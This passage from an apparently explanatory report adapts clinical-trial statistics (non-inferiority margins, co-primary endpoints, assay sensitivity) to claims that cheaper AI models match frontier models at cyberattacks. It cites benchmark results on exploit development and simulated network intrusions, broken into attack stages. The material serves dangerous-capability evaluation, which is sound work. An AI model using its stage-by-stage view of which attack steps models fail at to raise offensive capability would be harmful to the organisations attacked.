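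A margin set in odds is stricter than one set in percentage points at both ends of the scale, and it gives the same result whether the tester counts successes or failures. A margin set as a ratio of success or failure rates can give different results, because a model with a 90% success rate succeeds about 95% as often as one with a 95% success rate but fails twice as often. The disadvantage of odds is that few readers have an intuition for what a one-third drop in odds means.

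### Margins based on harm

A margin can also come from a judgement about when a model becomes useful to an attacker. Suppose a specialist has to check every attack a model proposes, and this is worth the cost only if at least half of them work. If the reference succeeds 60% of the time, the margin can be at most 10 points, because a model further behind would be useless for this purpose. If software can check the attacks at almost no cost, a model that succeeds 2% of the time may be useful to the attacker, as may one that succeeds 12% of the time. That is a reason to worry about both models, but it doesn't make them equally capable.

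The European Medicines Agency recommends a similar approach for drug trials. Companies should relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, look at differences that earlier trials treated as unimportant, and consult experts or patient representatives where evidence is sparse. The agency also warns that this is difficult when the outcome a trial measures is only loosely related to the one patients care about. This problem is severe for dangerous-capability tests, because they measure success on simulated tasks and nobody has good data on how many real attacks an extra 5 points would cause.

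Experts can therefore disagree about a margin without either being wrong. One may be thinking of an unskilled criminal who could be stopped by a small loss of reliability, and the other of a state team that can fix a model's errors. Experience in medicine suggests that more guidance will not remove such disagreements. The European Medicines Agency's older guideline, which the new draft is meant to replace, says that no rule can cover every clinical situation. Drug companies objected that the definition of M2 in the FDA's 2010 draft was vague and subjective. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version offered no new definition.

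The right margin also depends on the claim. ICH E10 says a margin should be "suitably conservative", which in a drug trial means small. For a dangerous capability, a small margin is sometimes the less cautious choice. Suppose the 95% interval for a candidate's shortfall runs from 8 to 14 points. The candidate matches the reference under a 15-point margin but is clearly behind under a 6-point margin. People should have to use a small margin when they argue from a match that restrictions are pointless, and a large one when they argue from a gap that defenders can relax.

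### Margins chosen after the results

A tester who has already seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. If the interval extends to a shortfall of 17 points, an 18-point margin produces a match. The usual limit on the rate of false matches then no longer holds, because no result could have failed.

For this reason the FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority from a company that tried to show that its drug was better, failed, and chose a margin only after the results were known. European regulators strongly discourage late margins because a company can hardly prove that the data did not influence its choice. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) explains that researchers are tempted to wait because a margin chosen early may turn out to be too small, which makes a match very hard to show, or too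 large, which makes the claim meaningless.

Researchers can also decline to claim a match even when the observed difference is small. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied how altering a language model's internal activity changes its harmful use of software tools. It compared two versions of the alteration, one based on the model's own responses and the other on those of a compressed copy. The effects differed by at most 1.8 percentage points, but the paper concluded that its main comparisons did not show that either version had an advantage or that the two were equivalent.

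*AgentFloor* (2026) compared Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, with GPT-5 at using software tools, and registered a margin of 10 points either way in advance. Overall, the two models were equivalent. Gemma was worse by more than the margin on the hardest of the six levels and better by more than the margin on the easiest. Results were inconclusive on three of the levels in between, and a wider margin, chosen afterwards, could have turned those three into matches. Registering the margin prevented it from being adjusted to suit the results, though it doesn't show that 10 points was the right number.

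Testers don't need to set a new margin every time. The FDA allows a company to reuse a margin justified in an earlier trial for the same disease if the evidence behind it is relevant to the new trial. If evaluators agreed on a margin for a widely used benchmark, later testers could adopt it and would have to explain any departure from it.

### Drift through successive comparisons

Even with a sound margin, losses can add up when each model is compared with the previous match instead of the frontier model. Suppose that model B matches frontier model A within 5 points, C matches B within 5 points, and so on down to F. Each of the five comparisons may be correct, yet F could be almost 25 points worse than A. If A solves 60% of tasks, F might solve little more than 35%. Clinical statisticians call this process biocreep.

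Margins that preserve a fraction of the advantage also drift when each model is compared with the previous one. If each model keeps 80% of its predecessor's advantage over a weak control, the fifth successor keeps about a third of the original advantage, or about 3% if each model keeps half.

These are worst cases, because some models will do better than their predecessors. But people looking for the cheapest model that still passes will tend to pick one near the edge of the margin, so the losses may not cancel out. Chained claims also tend to switch benchmarks along the way, and margins on different benchmarks can't be added together. If B matches A at finding flaws and C matches B at exploiting them, those results don't show how C compares with A at either task.

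This is the reverse of the drift that safety frameworks have to guard against, in which each new release may be slightly more dangerous than the last. The remedy in both cases is to compare each new model with the same fixed reference. To claim that F matches A, a tester should therefore compare F with A directly. That is difficult if A's developer has withdrawn it, so evaluators should save A's result on each task while they still have access. Later testers could then give F the same tasks, although they would again be relying on the constancy assumption, because A's results came from an older harness.

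### Is any margin for catastrophic harm arbitrary?

Some statisticians doubt that a fixed margin is the right basis for such claims. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) points out that the guarantee against false matches holds only for the chosen margin. Researchers must commit to a margin to get the guarantee, but they may be unable to defend their choice, in which case the guarantee may be of little use.

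This objection is strongest where the harm would be catastrophic. If a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, no gap in benchmark scores is obviously negligible. A developer that calls a 5-point gap acceptable has made a political judgement about other people's safety, though the statistics that follow can make it look technical.

One reply is to report the tightest margin the data support, which is the end of the confidence interval. For GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, the tester would report that CAISI's results rule out a shortfall of more than about 17 points on those tasks. The tester then doesn't have to choose a margin, because readers can apply their own. A reader who would tolerate a shortfall of 20 points can accept a match, but one who would tolerate only 10 cannot.

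Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether open-weight models could detect that somebody had altered their internal computation. The models scored 50.07% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Ferrara reported that any advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.15 percentage points, rather than only that the score was not significantly different from guessing, so readers can judge whether an ability that small would matter.

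Testers can still report the tightest margin selectively, by running ten benchmarks and publishing only the bound from the most flattering one. The European Medicines Agency raises a related problem with drug trials that also test secondary outcomes. Drawing conclusions from the end of the interval amounts to shrinking the margin until the test fails, which can raise the rate of false findings unless the investigators planned for it. AI testers should therefore name their benchmarks in advance and report the bound for every one.

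Reporting a bound also leaves readers to decide whether the gap is small enough. That suits a research paper, whose readers have different purposes, but a rule for lifting safeguards needs to set the largest acceptable gap before the test begins. Otherwise the developer can look at the bound and then decide that it is small enough. Even if the limit is partly arbitrary, publishing it early lets critics challenge it before anyone knows which models would meet it.

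## Choosing tasks that cover the whole dangerous activity

A margin applies only to the tasks in the test. If GLM-5.2 had come within 3 points of Opus 4.8 on CAISI's 285 challenges, it might still have been much worse at taking over a corporate network, because that takes more than breaking into a single flawed program. Hacking includes many kinds of work, and a tester has to list them before choosing tasks.

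### Turning "can hack" into a list

It helps to start from a specific harm, such as a criminal stealing data from a company, and list what the attacker would have to do. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages: scouting the target, getting in, securing a foothold, obtaining credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and achieving the objective. Other dangerous activities need different lists. In biology, for example, written planning and laboratory work would be separate stages.

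A model's success can also depend on which part of a program it attacks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Several publicly available models gained some control over the engine through flaws in its handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format, but none did so through flaws in its compiler. A benchmark with only WebAssembly flaws would have overstated these models' ability to attack browsers.

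A task's difficulty depends partly on the skill it requires and on how well the target is defended. AISI's 70 short tasks include two levels between newcomer and expert: 25 tasks for people with one to three years' experience and 19 for people with three to ten. AISI's 32-step simulated network, The Last Ones, is weakly defended and contains a route planted for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer network with stronger security and no planted route. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Even this test left out the hardest conditions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

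Seven stages, four types of target and four levels of difficulty make 112 combinations, so 20 tasks for each would mean 2,240 tasks. Nobody is likely to write that many, so the tester has to decide in advance which combinations the claim depends on. A coverage table records which combinations the test included. The table below covers the two tests that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 in July 2026.

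| Part of the activity | ExploitBench | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw | Not tested: the model receives the flaw and its fix | Partly tested: the weaknesses are deliberate |
| Developing an exploit | 41 flaws in one browser engine | Some steps, on weakly defended machines |
| Getting into the network | Not tested | Not tested: the model starts with access |
| Obtaining credentials and moving between machines | Not tested | Ten attempts at one network |
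| Stealing the data | Not tested | Ten attempts at one network |
| Avoiding detection | Not tested | Not tested: no defenders, no penalty for alarms |
| Attacking industrial equipment | Not tested | Not tested |

Empty cells limit what the tester can claim, but they don't invalidate a comparison. These two tests could support a claim about developing browser exploits or about attacking a small, weakly defended network from the inside, but not one about hacking in general.

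A coverage table also needs to record stages that a model never reached. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in which the attacker must get through office systems to reach industrial ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems. Its failure to finish therefore doesn't show how well it can attack industrial equipment, and "not reached" would be a fairer entry than "failed". AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers can get more evidence about later stages by starting some attempts partway through the attack.

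### Why a match at one stage does not carry over

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to show where models stop when developing an exploit. They divided the process into 16 milestones, grouped into five stages, and wrote programs to check each milestone. Every model had three attempts at each flaw. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws had at least one attempt that reached each stage.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
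|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
| Gain control inside the engine's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Get past the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run any code the attacker chooses | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the first stage, Kimi K2.6, an older open-weight model, scores the same as Mythos Preview, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that the two models match. Lee and Brumley don't count this score as much of an achievement, because the fix shows the model where the faulty code is. At the third stage, Kimi K2.6 scores zero and Mythos Preview scores 35.

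CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can make a flawed program crash, which is the second stage in the table, while ExploitBench also tests the later stages. This may help explain why GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Mythos 5 on CyberGym but much lower on ExploitBench.

Skill at isolated tasks may not carry over to a long attack either. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its short tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or could not keep a long plan going. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. Still, this is a good reason to list "carry out the whole attack" as a separate row in a coverage table.

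### How small gaps compound

If an attack needs five stages in a row, its overall success rate is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the success rate at that stage once the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose the stages are independent. A model that succeeds 98% of the time at each stage completes about 90% of attacks, while one that succeeds 90% of the time completes 59%. An 8-point gap at each stage has become a 31-point gap overall.

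A margin that looks strict for a single stage can therefore be far too loose for the whole attack. To finish within 10 points of the stronger model overall, the weaker model would have to succeed about 95.7% of the time at each stage, so the margin for each stage would have to be about 2.3 points.

The ExploitBench table shows how one difficult stage can largely determine the result. Mythos Preview triggered 90% of the flaws, gained control inside the barrier on 95% of those, got past the barrier on 60% of those, and ran its own code on 86% of those. Multiplying the four rates gives 44%, or 18 of 41 flaws. Lee and Brumley describe its rate of getting past the barrier as close to 100%, but they calculate that rate only from the 21 flaws on which it succeeded, leaving out the 14 on which it gained control inside the barrier but got no further.

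Testers often measure each stage of an attack separately, but those results don't determine how often a model completes the whole attack. A model that succeeds on 90% of targets at each of five stages could complete anywhere from 50% to 90% of attacks. It completes 90% if it always fails on the same difficult targets, 59% if failures at different stages are independent, and 50% if it fails on a different tenth of the targets at each stage. Measuring the overall rate therefore requires full attempts, although separate tests are useful for finding the stages where a model is weak.

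Retries can also close much of the gap. If both models get two independent tries at each stage, the weaker model's success rate rises from 90% to 99% per stage, and it completes 95% of attacks, while the stronger model completes nearly all. But on a real network, a failed try might alert somebody.

### Requiring a match at every essential stage

Drug regulators face the same problem when a treatment has to do several things. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of migraine, which causes pain but also nausea or sensitivity to light and sound. One approach is to call a drug effective only if it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA calls outcomes co-primary endpoints when a drug must succeed on all of them.

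For a parity claim, each essential stage is a co-primary endpoint. The null hypothesis is that the candidate falls short of the frontier model by at least the margin at one or more stages. To reject it, the tester has to show non-inferiority at every stage. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

This procedure needs no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason as TOST. If the candidate falls short at one stage, the tester will wrongly declare a match only if the candidate passes that stage's test by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

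Requiring a match at every stage reduces power, the chance of recognizing a match that really exists. If each of four independent tests has 80% power, all four will succeed only 41% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test would need about 95% power, which takes roughly 60% more tasks per stage. The loss is smaller if the results are correlated, as they may well be when one model takes all the tests. The FDA advises caution about using more than two co-primary endpoints. It also rejects allowing a higher error rate on each test to make up for the lost power.

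Testers should therefore keep the list of essential stages short and, like the margin, fix it before they see any results.

Comparing average success across all tasks requires fewer tasks than testing each stage separately, but it lets success at easy stages make up for failure at a hard one. In a hypothetical example, a reference model succeeds 90% of the time at each of five stages, while a candidate matches it at four but succeeds only 50% of the time at the last. If every stage has the same number of tasks, the candidate's average is 8 points lower, so with enough tasks it would pass a test that allows a 10-point margin. But if an attack requires all five stages and they are independent, the candidate would complete 33% of attacks and the reference 59%.

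The problem is worse when a benchmark has few hard tasks. Only 8 of AISI's 70 short tasks are at expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert tasks in April. If a reference model did equally well on those eight, a candidate that solved none of them but matched it on the other 62 would have an average score only about 8 percentage points lower. AISI avoided this by comparing models at each level of difficulty, although eight tasks are too few to show that two models closely match at expert level.

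Drug trials also combine outcomes, for example by counting a heart attack, a stroke or a death as the same kind of event. The FDA warns that the overall result can mislead if a drug mainly prevents the least serious event, and asks companies to report each type of event separately. In one kidney-disease trial, 52% of the first events were changes in a blood test and 29% were deaths.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

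UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 but before its weights were available. The table gives the main results. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports the leading US models' average on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives GLM-5.2's code execution result.

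| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | Not given | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever reaching the top stage. Even with partial credit, it was 44 points behind. That gap is wider than any sensible margin for a match, and a single failure at an essential stage is enough to reject a claim that Kimi K3 matches the leading models at hacking as a whole.

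The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones that end with stealing data from a protected internal database. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than half of the work. The 11.5-step gap therefore probably understates how far Kimi K3 was behind.

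Kimi K3's average also doesn't show how much its attempts varied. One attempt reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. In AISI's April tests, Opus 4.6 had almost the same average, 16 steps, but never completed the attack.

The comparison had other limits besides the gaps in the coverage table. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. Kimi K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores also drew on other kinds of hacking, so the overall ranking compares models on different sets of tasks. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which is right for comparing what the models can do but doesn't show what an attacker could get from the public versions. A parity claim also needs one specific reference model, but "leading US models" is an average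 over models that the published figures do not name.

The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 might do well on general benchmarks but badly on these tests. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of such work. This is speculation based on an allegation, but it describes how a model could match another almost everywhere and still lack one dangerous skill.

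AISI had planned to run its short hacking tasks on Kimi K3 once the model's weights were out, which would have filled some of the empty cells. As of 25 November, AISI's blog index listed no such follow-up. By then Kimi K3 was no longer the leading open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the leader in September.

### When one route is enough

Requiring a match at every stage may be too strict, because an attacker doesn't need to be good at everything. A criminal who is willing to rob any company can look for one whose weaknesses suit a cheap model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model,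 though still behind the leading models. A criminal who can find enough victims whose systems resemble those three scenarios may have little use for a frontier model. The other ten scenarios still matter for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, because the spy can't choose which scenario to face.

A claim that the candidate matches the reference on at least one route needs a correction for multiple testing, because each route is another chance to pass by luck. The FDA calculates that with a 2.5% error rate per test, the chance of at least one false success is about 7% for three independent tests and 22% for ten. The simplest correction is to divide the error rate by the number of routes, so each of ten routes would be tested at 0.25%. The opposite claim, that the candidate is safely behind, needs no correction because it has to pass a separate test on every route an attacker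 might take.

An attacker can also get help with a stage that the model can't manage. Booz Allen argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because the risk increasingly depends on the model together with its tools and harness, with people stepping in at critical decisions. The Last Ones already includes some help of this kind, since the model starts with access to the network. In the invented example above, if a hired expert took over the last stage and succeeded 90% of the time with either model, both would complete 59% of attacks and the gap would disappear.

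This weakens the case for testing every stage most when attackers can easily find the help. They can buy stolen passwords, but few people have the skills needed at the top of ExploitBench. For each flaw in the benchmark, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on one flaw with an approach that Lee and another experienced researcher had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably.

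Switching to OpenAI's own coding harness did not close this gap either. GPT-5.5 then gained control inside the barrier on 20 flaws instead of 13, but it achieved full code execution on only one, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. An attacker who can hire a skilled exploit developer may not need a model like Mythos. For an attacker who can't, a cheap model that fails at full code execution is not a substitute, and restricting the frontier model still prevents some attacks.

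## Checking that the test could have shown a gap

A test can cover every stage of an attack and still fail to distinguish two models. If the tasks are so easy that both models solve nearly all of them, their scores will be close, the confidence interval will be narrow and the candidate will pass almost any margin. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests can't detect this problem because they rely on the assumption that a real gap would have shown up in the scores.

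### Assay sensitivity

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of the ICH E10 guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference between treatments demonstrates that a trial has assay sensitivity, but a trial that finds a match usually contains no such evidence.

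For example, well-controlled trials of antidepressants known to work often fail to show that they beat a placebo, partly because many patients on placebo also improve. If a new antidepressant matched an old one in such a trial, that would be little evidence that the new one works. The guideline therefore calls for evidence that similar past trials reliably separated effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that the investigators ran the new trial well enough to do the same.

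Two drugs look more alike in a trial when patients skip doses or would have recovered anyway. A company trying to show that its drug is better has a strong reason to prevent these problems, while a company hoping for a match has less reason. Both still benefit from reducing random variation, which widens the confidence interval and makes a match harder to show. AI testers have similar incentives, since someone who wants to claim that a cheap model matches a frontier model gains nothing by making the tasks harder or the grading stricter.

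### Controls for an AI test

The most direct check is to give the same test to a model that other evidence shows to be weaker, and confirm that it fails to match the reference. The weaker model should trail the reference by roughly the margin. If it is much weaker than that, its failure shows only that the test can detect gaps far larger than the margin.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 898 real software flaws. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggers it and had two hours to turn that input into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and the other four models on no more than 15 each. This spread indicates that the test can detect large gaps at several levels of ability.

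A tester can't assume that an older model is weaker, though. Opus 4.6 solved 15 of the tasks and its successor, Opus 4.7, solved 7, partly because Opus 4.7 often gave up early after judging that a flaw was not exploitable. A tester could instead handicap a copy of the reference model, for example by removing one of its tools, much as some drug trials include a lower dose of the same drug.

The test also needs tasks of the right difficulty. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a task separates frontier models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. The table shows how large a model's advantage looks in percentage points when it has twice another model's odds of success on every task.

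| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

With a 5-point margin, the weaker model would count as a match in every row but the second. The test should therefore include many tasks that the reference solves only some of the time. Tasks that the reference always solves are still useful if the candidate might fail them. The tester can run a pilot with several models to find out which tasks distinguish them, then use fresh attempts for the real comparison.

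Tests of flaw-finding also need negative controls, which are tasks with no flaw to find. Without them, a program that flags all code as vulnerable gets a perfect score. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combined four AI agents into a detector that caught 82.7% of vulnerable code samples, slightly more than a model trained specifically for the task. But the detector could not distinguish vulnerable code from safe code, since it also flagged 86 of 102 samples in which developers had already fixed the flaw. The same was true without its library of examples, when it caught 92.0% of the vulnerable samples and flagged 94.1% of the fixed ones.

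A simple remedy is to subtract a model's false-positive rate, the share of safe samples it flags, from its detection rate. A program that flags everything then scores zero, and MultiVer scores about −2 points. False positives matter in practice because most code is safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions contain a flaw and two models each find 9 of them. If one model flags 10% of the safe functions and the other flags 85%, the first raises 99 false alarms and the second about 840.

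Frontier models also raise many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which favours a specialised model, measured their false-positive rates at 15% to 46%. Models can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), models reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code in fewer than 30% of their responses.

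### How a real gap disappears

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Both models always solve 60 of them, neither can solve another 20, and on the last 20 the reference succeeds 80% of the time and the candidate 40%. Their overall scores are 76% and 68%, so a 40-point gap has shrunk to 8 points and would fit inside a 10-point margin. In general,

observed gap = share of tasks that can separate the models × gap on those tasks.

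More tasks of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure the 8-point gap more precisely.

Tasks that everybody solves accumulate as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models can reach. Their saturation index is

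S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by its standard error. If the five models are tied, S is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, S is about 0.02. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7. Some of these may only be stagnant, meaning that the top models are bunched together well below the maximum, because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

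Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index uses a standard error that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. But a larger benchmark also has an advantage when the extra tasks can separate the models.

Hacking benchmarks have quickly become too easy. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, says his company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public benchmarks were "totally saturated". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI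 lifted its limit on computing. These tasks can't show which model is better at long, difficult work.

Tasks that are too hard also produce ties. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, so the test can distinguish between stronger models but not between these two.

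A task that every model fails may be broken. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers to suspect the task or its grading first when they see a 0% success rate over many attempts. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of command-line tasks, asks for evidence that a working solution passes and an empty submission fails.

Many ExploitGym tasks have no known solution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws let an attacker run code at all. If 65% do, a 10-point gap between two models on those flaws would appear as 6.5 points on the whole benchmark. Epoch AI corrected for this by treating 65% as the maximum score.

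Leaked test material can produce a false match if a candidate has memorized answers that the reference has to work out. Passing faulty tasks can be a sign of such memorization. *How good is Mythos?* describes an OpenAI audit that found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Some of the tests reject correct solutions, for example because they require a function name that isn't in the problem description. A fair score could therefore hardly exceed about 84%, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. The analysis suggests that the model memorized answers, while Anthropic says memorization doesn't mainly explain the model's improvement.

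*CTFusion* (2026) tested AI agents on live hacking contests and on an older public collection of contest problems. Most combinations of model and agent did more than twice as well on the old problems. Contest ratings suggest the two sets were about equally hard, but the study could not fully separate the effects of leaks and difficulty. It also found that web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), several of that agent's answers came from public solutions. But *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage on tasks whose flaws had become public before a model's training data ended.

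Testers can look for leaks by rewriting public questions and seeing how far a model's score falls. The new versions may also be harder, so *CleanScore* (2026) also rewrites unpublished questions and measures the drop on those. In a hypothetical example, if the score fell by 12 points on the public questions and 4 points on the private ones, leaks would account for roughly 8 points. Both drops are uncertain, so the method gives a range for the effect of leaks.

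Grading errors can shrink gaps too. If a grader randomly reverses 10% of its verdicts, a true success rate of p appears as 0.1 + 0.8p, so a 20-point gap appears as 16 points.

Lenient grading matters more when it benefits one model more than the other. In ExploitGym, a model proves that it has run unauthorized code by retrieving a secret string. Mythos Preview did so on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. An AI judge then checked whether each attack had used the intended flaw, and the totals fell to 157 and 120, which widened the gap from 16 tasks to 37. The strict count is the right one for a claim about exploiting a given flaw, but the looser count is more relevant to a claim about breaking into a program by any means, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

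In an audit of 58 successful attacks, one judge agreed with human experts every time, while the other wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that had used a different flaw. Only the second judge graded Mythos Preview. At that error rate, perhaps 5 of the model's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, far too few to explain its lead of 37.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 arrived a few weeks after Mythos Preview, and the first comparisons made them look equal. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the gap was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as "nearly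 as good", and *How good is Mythos?* called the two "essentially tied" on all comparable hacking evaluations.

AISI's expert tasks could separate some models. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, about 20 points behind GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. But a gap that large doesn't show that the test could detect one of 5 or 10 points. The four scores exactly match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105, which is consistent with 21 tasks and five attempts at each. If that was the design, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would run from about −10 to 15 points, even if every attempt were independent. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, which would make the interval wider. Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's April report, so its score differed between the two reports by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5.

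In June, Epoch AI gave two reasons why the models had looked so similar. One was that some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved partway through development, which was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The companies in Anthropic's restricted release had a much stronger version. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint in May, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A difference that large could easily arise by chance in so few attempts, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The original finding of a match may have been correct for the early checkpoint, but it was wrong to apply it to the version that companies were using.

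The other reason was that several of the benchmarks were close to saturated. Analysts disagreed about whether this was true of CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* considered it unsaturated and treated it as the strongest evidence against a large jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI suspected that it was essentially saturated. About 5% of its flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, and frontier models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time if a crash from any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore reflect unclear instructions more than a lack of skill. CyberGym can still distinguish weaker models, such as Opus 4.6, which scored 74%. But if it can no longer distinguish the best models from each other, the near-identical scores of GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 are weak evidence that those two models match.

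Epoch AI then combined about fifteen benchmarks, including the newer and harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym, into an index of hacking ability and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). In May, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled an older set of results and put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, with leads over the trend of 1.4 and 0.75 months. The two analyses differed in method as well as benchmarks, so harder tests may not account for the whole change.

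The overlap between Epoch's intervals doesn't mean that the models match, because each interval describes one model's distance from the trend, and any error in the trend line affects both. A direct comparison is more informative. Of the ExploitGym tasks that only one of the two models solved, Mythos Preview solved 66 and GPT-5.5 solved 29. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's lead is roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

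GPT-5.5 would nevertheless pass a non-inferiority test on ExploitGym with a 10-point margin, because both models failed the same 712 of the 898 tasks. Yet the relative gap is large, with GPT-5.5 succeeding only about three-quarters as often as Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successful tasks with standard security protections switched on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Mythos Preview also led in full code execution on ExploitBench.

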